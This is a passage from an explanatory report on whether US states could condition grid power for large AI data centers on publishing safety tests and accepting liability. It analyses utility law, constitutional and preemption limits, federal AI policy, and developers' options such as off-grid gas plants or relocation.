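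Without FERC, the Texas commission regulates more of the connection process, but it can't regulate for any additional purposes. It has only the powers that the Texas Legislature gave it, which is why the community questions in the governor's audit have weak legal support. A data center operator in Dallas that refused to publish its AI safety tests could challenge the commission's authority on much the same grounds as an operator in Ohio could.

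### When a legislature writes the condition

*NAACP v. FPC* left Congress free to give a power regulator a new task, and state legislatures can do the same for their own commissions. A state could pass a law that bars utilities from supplying a data center above 100 megawatts until the state's AI agency confirms that the developer has published certain safety tests. Enforcing that condition would then be part of the commission's job, so it would have the authority it lacked. The developer would also have trouble using the state's general ban on undue discrimination to challenge the condition, since judges normally let a specific new law override an older general one.

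If the legislature only told the commission to approve large connections "in the public interest", a court could read the phrase as the Supreme Court did and limit it to electricity. A clear law would specify the tests, who judges them and the consequence of failing to publish them.

Recent laws and bills have mostly concerned costs. AI Now describes a Georgia bill, SB 34, which would keep the cost of serving data centers out of other customers' rates unless the utility allocated it according to demand. Virginia lawmakers introduced a bill in 2024 to make the state commission investigate whether other customers were subsidizing data centers, and California's SB 57 tells its commission to assess similar risks. A commission could probably do much of this under its ordinary powers over rates, so such laws mainly require it to act. An AI safety law would have to give it a new power.

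A state law could deny retail service to a campus without a safety certificate, but it could not change the transmission rates that FERC had approved or order PJM to stop studying the utility's request, because both are under federal authority. The certificate requirement would also have to satisfy the Constitution.

### When the public owns the utility

City-owned utilities and some cooperatives, which belong to their customers, are exempt from most of FERC's authority. FERC's PJM order, for example, did not require a response from Cleveland's city utility or the East Kentucky Power Cooperative. But FERC kept the power to review their charges where these are part of PJM's tariff. A data center supplied by Cleveland's utility would also still depend on PJM's transmission system.

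A city council that sets its own utility's rates may have more freedom than a state commission. It can pass local laws and control land use as well as approve the terms of electricity service, so it need not justify every demand as part of setting rates. State law and the city's charter would determine whether it could require a developer to publish AI safety tests. A separately elected utility board usually has narrower powers, and state law may require it to treat customers reasonably, as cryptocurrency miners argued in Grant County.

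The size of a data center campus puts a practical limit on what a city can demand. A 500-megawatt campus may need more power than all of the city's existing customers combined, so the city's utility would have to buy most of that power from other companies and might need new lines to deliver it. If the developer then left, residents might have to pay the remaining costs, as both the utility's customers and its owners. A council would therefore need strong payment terms before it could safely bargain for anything else.

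## What do the Constitution and federal AI policy stop a state from demanding?

Under the Constitution, a state has broad power to make AI developers pay for harm their models cause, but less power to make them publish what they know about those models. Federal AI policy sets no firm limit yet, because Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

Suppose a state law forbids utilities from connecting a data center above 100 megawatts unless the AI developer that will use it publishes its safety tests and accepts liability for serious harm its models cause, whether or not it was careless. Because the legislature wrote these terms itself, the state's utility commission has the explicit authority that the Federal Power Commission lacked in *NAACP v. FPC*. A developer that rejects the terms would have to argue that the law is unconstitutional or that federal law overrides it.

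The developer can raise constitutional objections because the terms come from a state. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a privately owned utility was not acting for the state when it cut off a customer's power, even though Pennsylvania regulated it closely. A private utility that chose these terms on its own might therefore avoid the constitutional objections, but it would still face objections under utility law.

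### Giving up a right in return for power

California tried a similar bargain with truckers in the 1920s. Frost & Frost, a trucking company, hauled citrus fruit under a private contract. To keep using the highways, it needed a certificate from the state's Railroad Commission, and accepting one would have made it a common carrier, a business that must serve the general public under state regulation. In *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California could bar such truckers from its highways entirely, but held that it could not require them to become common carriers in order to use the highways.

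The decision is a leading example of the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which bars a government from requiring someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. It defeats the simplest defense of the hypothetical law, that a state that can refuse a developer 500 megawatts can also attach any terms it likes.

A state can still protect whatever it is giving access to. Six years after *Frost*, in *Stephenson v. Binford*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required private truckers to get permits, partly because the growing number of trucks burdened the highways. Requiring data centers to accept curtailment protects the grid in much the same way, but a requirement to publish safety tests does not. In *Great Northern Ry. Co. v. Cahill* (1920), the Court ruled against a state commission that had ordered a railroad to install cattle scales, because the scales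 helped people trade cattle but had no substantial relation to transporting them.

The Court decided *Frost* and *Cahill* in a period when it often struck down business regulation. A modern court would probably let a state require the scales. But the justices cited *Frost* again in 2013, and the rule about conditions is still good law.

That rule helps a developer only if the state is asking it to give up a constitutional right, and nobody has a constitutional right to be held liable only when at fault. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, a 1978 case about the liability limit for nuclear accidents, the Court repeated that no one has a vested interest in keeping a rule of common law unchanged. The state could make AI developers liable without fault through an ordinary statute, so requiring them to accept that liability in return for electricity takes away little that the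 Constitution protects. Under *Terral*, however, the state could not also require them to promise to stay out of federal court.

A publication requirement is harder to defend because the developer has a right not to speak, and its tests may contain trade secrets, which the law treats as property.

### Does the demand have to fit the project?

The Supreme Court applies stricter tests when a government asks for property in return for a building permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency worried that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the sand would not protect that view. The Court required an "essential nexus", meaning the condition must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit.

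In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court also limited how much a government can demand. An Oregon city would let a store owner expand only if the owner gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. The demand had some connection to the flooding and traffic that a bigger store might cause, but the city had not shown "rough proportionality" between the demand and those effects.

The Court later applied both tests to demands for money in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a traffic fee of more than $23,000 for one manufactured home, it held that conditions are not exempt from these tests just because a legislature wrote them, so the imagined law would not be exempt on that ground either.

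A condition on electricity supply might avoid these tests. All four cases were about permits to use land, and the Supreme Court has never applied the tests to utility service. The tests also cover only demands that would count as taking property if the government made them outright. In *Koontz*, the Court said that taxes and user fees are not takings, and a charge for connecting to the grid looks much like a user fee.

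A developer could answer that land zoned for a data center is worth little without power, and that a monopoly utility has as much leverage as a permit office. This argument is reasonable where no other supply exists, but weaker for a company that can generate its own power.

If the tests did apply, the state could easily justify charging the campus for its own substation. Whether it could justify requiring the developer to publish safety tests would depend on why it could refuse the connection. If the only reason is a shortage of power, publishing safety tests would not relieve it, just as the path did not protect the view. If the reason is that very large AI projects can be dangerous, publication serves the same purpose as refusal. Proportionality would still be a problem, because a threshold of 100 megawatts is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular developer's models are. The Court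 left open in *Sheetz* whether a legislature must tailor a rule for a whole class of projects as closely as an official must tailor a demand on one owner.

Trade secrets raise a related problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had to give the federal government health and safety data before it could sell its products. The Court held that a company that submitted data knowing the government might disclose it had accepted that risk in return for the right to sell. A state would argue the same about a developer that applies for power. But in *Nollan*, the Court refused to treat permission to build on one's own land as a comparable benefit, and the developer would argue that electricity from a monopoly should be treated like that permission.

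The Supreme Court may soon clarify part of this. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists a pending petition from drug makers in Oregon, which requires them to explain their prices. The question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets. Even if Oregon wins, AI developers could argue that their industry is much less regulated than medicine.

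### When can a state make a company publish something?

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts apply three standards to laws that make companies speak. The choice of standard often decides the case.

Courts usually start by applying strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

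Courts apply the intermediate standard from *Central Hudson* (1980) to commercial speech, such as advertising. In that case, New York's utility commission had banned utilities from advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban. Under the Court's test, the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

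The easiest standard for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee representation to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court upheld the rule because it covered only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, was reasonably related to preventing deception, and was not unduly burdensome.

States relied on *Zauderer* for many kinds of disclosure until *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In that case, the Court ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers post notices about their services and about state-funded options, including abortion. The majority wrote that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now argue that almost any disputed subject is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have blocked cancer warnings about two chemicals, acrylamide and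 glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

### What recent rulings allow

The most relevant recent cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. They suggest that a state can often make a company report facts about its own product, but not its opinions on contested subjects.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how their rules defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Companies also had to count the posts they had flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked these reporting requirements, but suggested that California could still make a company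 publish its existing moderation policies.

The same court also blocked a requirement that online services report on the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges objected to making businesses give their opinion on what content is harmful. The precedent is awkward for AI safety because a developer's risk assessment also involves deciding what counts as harm.

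California had more success defending a law on AI training data, which requires developers to publish a summary covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes personal information and when the developer collected it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports. He reasoned that customers could use the facts to compare models, and that the law was not aimed at influencing what the models produce.

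But Bernal used the intermediate standard instead of *Zauderer*, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win after both sides presented more evidence. xAI appealed. In July, the Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported greater transparency, arguing that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

A climate ruling from November 9, 2026, draws the clearest distinctions so far. Business groups had challenged two California laws that Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, describes as the first of their kind in the country. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report their own emissions and the emissions from the energy they buy. The court blocked a requirement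 to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which companies often have to estimate. It also blocked a requirement to report how climate change might affect a company's finances, because such reports call for predictions and value judgments.

The table applies these distinctions to three kinds of information that the imagined law might cover.

| What the developer must publish | Closest comparison | Likely standard |
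|---|---|---|
| The tests it ran on its own models, and the scores | Training data; a company's own emissions | Intermediate |
| How its customers use the models | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Strict |
| How likely its models are to cause a catastrophe | Climate-risk reports; reports on risks to children | Strict |

The choice of tests could still create legal problems. A developer required to report how often a model gives working instructions for a known cyberattack could answer with a number, but one required to report how often the model spreads "misinformation" would have to adopt the state's view of what misinformation is.

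Under the intermediate standard, the developer would also argue that full publication is more extensive than necessary. A complete record of a weapons test might help someone build the weapon, and a summary would give customers most of the information they need. The state could meet this objection by letting developers leave out dangerous details and trade secrets, or by asking them to file the full results confidentially with an AI regulator. A developer could still bring a speech claim against a confidential filing requirement, but the claim would be weaker.

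In the climate case, the judges also said that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. A court could likewise ask why a state that wants safer models forces developers to speak instead of setting safety standards. But a developer might challenge those standards too, by arguing that a model's answers are speech.

All of these rulings are preliminary or open to further appeal, and courts in Texas or Ohio do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court could also change the rules nationwide. xAI supported the drug makers in the Oregon case because the Ninth Circuit had upheld the price disclosures under the intermediate standard. xAI argued in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that a lower standard makes sense only when a business is already advertising, not when it would rather stay silent. Otherwise, it warned, a state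 could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work.

The climate ruling weakens that warning, since the Ninth Circuit found limits eight months later. But the Supreme Court has shown interest in the Oregon case. On June 22 it asked for the federal government's views, which it does for only about a dozen petitions each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). If the Court takes the case and accepts xAI's argument, even a demand for bare test scores might have to survive strict scrutiny.

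### Trade between states

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long held that this also bars states from favoring their own residents and businesses, even where Congress has passed no law. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), New Hampshire's utility commission had ordered a company to stop exporting hydroelectric power, to keep it for customers in the state. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state cannot reserve such a resource for its own people.

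The imagined law passes this test because it treats local and outside developers alike. It would probably fail if it waived the terms for companies based in the state or put them first in the queue. A US state would also need to be careful about copying the Canadian schemes that reward local benefits and domestic data storage.

The developer might complain instead that the law controls what it does elsewhere, because it would have to publish tests of models trained in other states. Pork producers made a similar complaint about a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so the law mostly affected farms in those states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling business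 elsewhere.

Most of the justices would still let companies argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. That argument would be hard to win here, because a developer can publish one set of test results for the whole country, whereas a pig farmer who wants to sell in California may have to rebuild a barn. The liability term would be more open to challenge if it covered injuries outside the state.

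A government has more freedom when it is the seller. For example, the Court let South Dakota sell cement from a state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage. A city with its own power company might hope to use this exception to impose the safety terms, but two later cases limit it.

In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it out. Four justices concluded that a state can choose its terms as a seller of logs but cannot use them to control the processing business, where it was not a participant. A city that sells electricity does not train AI models either, so a condition on those models applies to a business in which the city takes no part. A court might still uphold the condition if it does not favor local companies, since the city would then have less need for the market-participant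 exception.

In the other case, *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin was acting as a buyer and refused to do business with companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Court saw this as punishment rather than an ordinary purchasing decision, and held that it interfered with the federal system for enforcing that law. A city that denied power to developers with a record of AI violations would also be punishing them, but no federal AI law yet sets up an enforcement system that the city could interfere with. Regardless, being the seller would not protect the city from a First Amendment claim.

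### What nuclear power shows about federal law

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The closest precedent for using power regulation to control a dangerous technology is *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983). California had banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities argued that this intruded on federal control of nuclear safety.

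The Supreme Court agreed that Congress had reserved radiation safety for the federal government, so a state could not block a plant on the grounds that the reactor was dangerous. But Congress had left states their traditional authority over whether a new plant was needed, what it would cost and whether it would be reliable. California said its concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to send their waste might run out of storage and have to shut down at customers' expense. The Court accepted that explanation, declined to look for a hidden motive, and upheld the law.

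Congress has not passed a similar statute for AI, so the state can openly give its real reason for the imagined law, which is safety. If such a statute existed, that stated purpose would probably cause the law to fail, and the state would have to rely on the weak argument that unsafe developers might leave other customers with unpaid bills.

Even a federal AI safety statute might not preempt the liability term. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the family of a worker contaminated with plutonium sued the company that ran the plant. The Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law. The justices saw some tension in letting a state punish conduct it could not regulate, but concluded that Congress had been willing to accept it. Courts interpreting a future AI statute would likewise look at what Congress intended.

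### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The task force can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful.

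Several other parts of the order could affect the imagined law:

- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, including any that make developers disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment.
- States with laws on that list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

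A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and this order contains no claim to do so. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that point days after the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can still pressure a state through lawsuits and lost funding. A legislature might give up a disclosure rule for a few data centers to avoid losing broadband grants.

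The order's exception for "AI compute and data center infrastructure" applies only to the bill that the president's advisers were to draft for Congress. Although its wording seems to cover the imagined law, the exception does not restrict the task force or protect a state's broadband money. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* therefore argues that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt state data center laws.

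Even under that bill, the exception might not cover the whole state law. A rule about who pays for a substation clearly concerns infrastructure, but the administration could argue that a rule about safety tests regulates AI models and uses the power connection only for enforcement.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, and on April 24, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity.

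That argument would not help against the imagined law, which has nothing to do with race or sex. The case shows more about how federal pressure works. Cole's *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law as Weiser agrees* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for now and that the judge suspended the deadlines in the case. In May the governor signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Much of the law was therefore removed without a court deciding whether it was valid.

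In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law. The president had asked the agency to address laws that make models change truthful answers. A duty to publish test results doesn't require a model to change its answers, so it would be hard to override on that basis.

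### What Congress might do

Congress could settle the question by statute, and its drafts have moved in the states' favor. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state would have struggled to defend the publication term under that wording.

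The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. The duty to publish safety tests clearly falls under transparency, but the liability term does not clearly fall under any of the three. The bill also preserves state laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary negligence law, but a special liability rule for large AI developers would not qualify.

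Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum and let states go further. The publication term would then survive if it protected the public more than the federal rule did, but that isn't always obvious. For example, a state might require more tests than Congress but apply the rule only above 100 megawatts, which would protect people better from some developers and not at all from others.

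Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which makes that chamber more likely to pass a federal minimum than a ban on state laws. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Which parts would probably survive

The liability term has the better chance of surviving a legal challenge. A court would probably uphold it if it covered only people injured in the state, defined serious harm clearly and let the developer contest each claim. Tying it to a 100-megawatt connection adds legal risk but little protection, because the state could put the same rule in a general liability statute, which would also cover developers that use less power or train their models elsewhere.

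Courts would probably uphold only part of the publication term. A duty to report which tests a developer ran on its own models, and the results, is defensible under current Ninth Circuit rulings, especially with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. Courts would probably strike down a duty to predict catastrophes or explain how customers behave. A state could obtain more of the information by having the developer send it to an AI regulator in confidence, but the public would then learn less.

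If a court strikes down either the publication term or the liability term, it could strike down the other too, because it has to decide whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law to stand alone. California now faces that question about its emissions law, and could lose the reporting duties that the judges allowed along with the one they blocked. A legislature can lower the risk by stating in the law that publication and liability are separate duties, and that a utility must connect a developer that meets whichever remains in force.

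## Can AI companies avoid the conditions by making their own power or moving?

A company with enough money can avoid the grid's terms by building its own gas plant, or it can choose another state. But both options take time, and delay is so expensive that most AI companies would probably accept disclosure and payment conditions to get power sooner. Open-ended liability is more likely to drive them away. A government can also use environmental permits to regulate sites that never connect to the grid, as Texas did for about eight weeks in the fall of 2026.

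### What a month without power costs

Two days after Governor Abbott froze connections in August 2026, the energy research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of Texas projects, about a fifth of all the data center capacity planned in the United States. The headline of *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) puts the cost at up to $15 billion.

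Those two numbers measure different things. Utility Dive's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the projects were at an early stage, and that BNEF expected only about 1.2 gigawatts to open between spring 2026 and March 2027. The loss is the rent that data centers would miss during that period. BNEF put it at $8 billion if 60 percent of the delayed capacity was for AI. According to Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* (2026), an investor newsletter, the loss would be about $2 billion if 10 percent was for AI and would reach $15 billion only if all of it was.

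BNEF's estimate that AI computing earns about $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month is more useful for judging a single project. At that rate, the imagined 500-megawatt campus would earn $880 million a month, or about $29 million a day. The table compares this with the cost of three conditions, using assumed figures for the cost of disclosure and the odds of a disaster.

| Condition | Cost to the campus | Time needed to earn that much |
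|---|---|---|
| Answering a detailed questionnaire | $2 million, once | Less than 2 hours |
| An 85% minimum bill, if the campus uses no power at all | $76.5 million a year | Less than 3 days |
| Unlimited liability, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion claim | $50 million a year on average | Less than 2 days |

These comparisons somewhat overstate the strength of the state's position, because revenue isn't profit and a late campus still earns money once it opens. But even if only a tenth of the revenue were profit, a month's delay would cost $88 million, more than a year of minimum bills.

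Companies' reactions to the Texas audit fit this arithmetic. According to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*, Dave Dardis, an executive at the power producer Constellation, said developers could provide the information quickly and called the pause "a temporary measure that is manageable". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that had defended confidentiality, said it hoped the review would separate responsible companies from the rest, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026).

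Liability is different because the worst case could cost far more than the average. A $50 billion claim would equal almost five years of the campus's revenue and could bankrupt the developer, so the developer would be risking its whole business to get power at one site. Lenders might refuse to finance a project on those terms even if the developer was willing to sign. A cap on liability or an insurance requirement would make the cost easier to compare with that of a delay.

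### Building a private power plant

CleanView, which tracks energy projects, reported in August 2026 that Amazon was developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas with its own gas plant and no grid connection. Thirty miles away, Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2 gigawatts. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, sees the two projects as a sign that large companies are starting to give up on utilities, which can take five to seven years to connect a large data center.

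A campus that never connects to the grid owes the utility no minimum bill and takes no curtailment orders, but it has to buy spare generators because it can't draw on the grid when one breaks down. If the imagined campus installed 650 megawatts of generators to be sure of having 500, at $2,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $1.3 billion, or about six weeks of revenue by BNEF's estimate. The price of a power plant is therefore a weak deterrent for a company facing a wait of several years.

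The equipment for generating power off the grid is hard to get. Pomerantz reports a global shortage of combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants for round-the-clock use, which use the waste heat from one turbine to drive another. Many off-grid projects plan to use other engines instead, including some designed to run only when demand peaks. xAI ran gas turbines near Memphis without a permit until it could get a grid connection.

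The Memphis site also shows that private power can be temporary. A company that starts on its own generators and connects later will still face the utility's conditions, but by then it is earning money, so it can wait for better terms.

Estimates of how many companies will go off the grid may be too high. A Bloom Energy report found that nearly a third of developers planned campuses powered entirely on site by 2030, according to Energy Central. Bloom sells on-site power equipment, so it benefits from the impression that many companies will generate their own power. Pomerantz accepts that many of the announced gas projects are speculative and will never be built.

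Pomerantz cites a Bloomberg report that the off-grid gas projects BNEF is tracking would raise emissions from the US power sector by 20 to 33 percent if they were all built. Gas supplies about 40 percent of US power, so a campus on the grid gets part of its electricity from other sources, while an off-grid gas-powered campus burns gas for all of it unless the owner adds renewables.

The Texas Tribune reports that the permit for Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch, in Pecos County, allows it to release up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, nearly 5 percent of Canada's total. The permit covers 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation, according to Hester (2026). At the same rate, a plant for the 500-megawatt campus would release about 2.2 million tons a year. A state that tightened its grid terms to protect residents from higher bills could therefore increase air pollution if developers built their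 own gas plants instead.

### Laws on private power sales

Most states let a company generate electricity for its own use, but the local utility's monopoly often prevents the company from selling that power to others.

Florida's rule is one of the strictest. PW Ventures wanted to build a power plant at an industrial site owned by Pratt & Whitney, the engine maker, and sell it the electricity. In *PW Ventures v. Nichols* (1988), the Florida Supreme Court held that selling power to even one customer made PW Ventures a public utility. Pratt & Whitney could have avoided the problem by owning the plant itself. Iowa's Supreme Court was more permissive in *SZ Enterprises v. Iowa Utilities Board* (2014), letting a solar developer sell power to the city of Dubuque from panels on a city building without becoming a public utility.

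The distinction matters for data centers because several companies usually share the work. Universal Asset Owners reports that Microsoft would buy power from the Chevron project under a 20-year contract. In Florida, the seller in such a deal would probably count as a public utility. A landlord that generates power and charges its AI tenants for it might also count as one.

In Texas, Senate Bill 6 generally requires a new large customer to get the state commission's approval before taking power directly from a plant that already supplies the grid. Without this rule, the customer could divert that plant's output from everyone else without going through the normal connection process. The rule does not stop a company from building a new plant for itself.

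Restricting private electricity sales would strengthen a utility's bargaining position, but mostly against smaller developers. Amazon can afford to own a power plant, while a startup that rents space usually can't.

### Permits that reach beyond the grid

Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, counts more than 1,800 projects seeking grid connections in Texas. At least 1,500 of them fell outside ERCOT's eligibility check for the state's audit, although ERCOT sent its community questions to some of those too. Most of the larger ones gained little from being excluded, because they still had to wait for a later round of studies. Off-grid campuses didn't have to wait for these studies and aren't included in the count.

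On September 21, Abbott closed much of this gap by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state water board finished their audits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the agency also had to consider the audit's findings in later permit decisions. The governor also wanted data centers to keep a set distance from their neighbors and not use water that local communities need, according to *Gov. Abbott Orders Halt to Texas Data Center Permits Pending State Audits* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026).

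A gas plant needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid, so this order could delay a project like Amazon's, which ERCOT could not do. The order came too late for some of the largest projects. Regulators had already approved the air permit for Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo with 90 gas turbines. Hester calls it the second-largest such permit in the country and reports that, a month after getting it, the developer applied to add another five gigawatts.

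*Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the agency had resumed its reviews by November 17. Abbott had lost his bid for reelection two weeks earlier. *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) links the restart to the completion of ERCOT's audit, although ERCOT is not due to file its reports until December 10. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

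New York relied on environmental permits from the start. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which Jones Day (2026) describes as the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers. Universal Asset Owners reports that the order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for sites of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year while the state writes new rules. The imagined campus couldn't avoid the order by building its own gas plant in New York, because the plant would need a state permit too.

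New York's pause has a time limit, so companies can plan around it more easily than the Texas one, which had no end date. The limit also weakens the threat, because a developer with an early-stage project may wait out the year.

A permit's leverage depends on how closely officials review it. Texas regulators let some data centers, including OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, begin with minor air permits that are more common for dry cleaners and auto body shops, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. Kathryn Guerra, a former agency employee who now works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, said the agency grants these permits very quickly, often without the public knowing. A developer that can get one in a few weeks has little reason to offer the state anything in return.

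Environmental agencies are also limited in what they can require. An air regulator can demand cleaner engines or smoke controls. But its authority comes from environmental law, just as a utility commission's comes from utility law, so it would struggle to justify refusing a permit because a developer hadn't published its AI safety tests. Permits therefore let a state reach more sites, but don't give it much more power over the AI models inside them.

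### Do companies move when terms tighten?

There is little direct evidence so far. By mid-August no company had canceled a Texas project because of the pause, according to the newsletter Universal Asset Owners. It cites Meta's $14 billion venture in El Paso as a sign of continued confidence, but Meta announced it on July 28, before the pause, and El Paso isn't on ERCOT's grid. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether companies are quietly choosing other states for their next projects.

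The newsletter reports that in August the federal government's energy forecasters cut their forecast for growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14 percent to 6 percent because of the pause. This shows that they expected fewer data centers to open on time, but not whether they expected projects to wait in Texas or move to another state such as Oklahoma, since either would lower the forecast.

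Developers seem to choose locations partly by how fast they can get power. Bloom's report projected that Texas would pass 40 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2028, while California, Oregon and Northern Virginia lost ground because of connection delays. This suggests that delays drive companies away, which is a different problem from strict conditions. Developers could still prefer a state that sets demanding conditions but connects a campus in two years to one that sets none but takes six.

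How easily a company can move depends mainly on how far its project has progressed. A company that hasn't bought land can compare a dozen states, but one that already has a building would have to find a new site, apply for new permits and join another queue. If that took six months longer than accepting the conditions, the company would give up about $5.3 billion in revenue from the imagined campus to avoid a minimum bill of $76.5 million a year.

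Lawyers have responded by trying to keep their clients free to move for longer. Pillsbury advises companies to make financing and large equipment orders depend on passing ERCOT's checks, where appropriate. Troutman Pepper Locke told developers to check whether a pause would let them extend deadlines or end their land contracts. If companies delay their spending, a late refusal will cost them less, and the state will have less leverage over them.

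States used to compete for data centers by offering tax breaks, which pushed terms downward, but this happens less now. Jones Day counts at least 15 states that have introduced or considered moratoriums or similar restrictions, and describes the shift as bipartisan. BloombergNEF's *States Put Data Centers on Pause* reports that Pennsylvania is also moving to slow projects. In Oklahoma, an obvious alternative to Texas, lawmakers unanimously passed a bill in May that would require developers of sites of 75 megawatts or more to notify regulators within 60 days of acquiring land. A company that leaves one state to avoid a payment or disclosure rule may soon meet a similar rule in the next. A condition about AI safety or liability would be easier to avoid by moving, because no state has one yet.

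AI companies could also move to another country. When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines to the United States and Kazakhstan. Universal Asset Owners predicts that some investment will go to Gulf and Asian countries where the government controls both permits and power. AI developers have more to lose than miners from a sudden move, since their data centers cost far more and some customers need their data kept in their own country. But developers also have more ways to split their work between places. A developer could train its models abroad and still sell access to them in the state whose conditions it avoided, so a rule that applies to every developer selling there would be harder to escape than one that applies only to data centers.

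### Faster connections in return for commitments

One view is that strict terms will push AI companies off the grid. Other customers would then have fewer large users to share the grid's fixed costs, and the state would have less information about AI projects. Some energy companies saw the Texas pause as an opportunity to sell on-site power, which gives this warning some support, although those companies also have an interest in promoting it.

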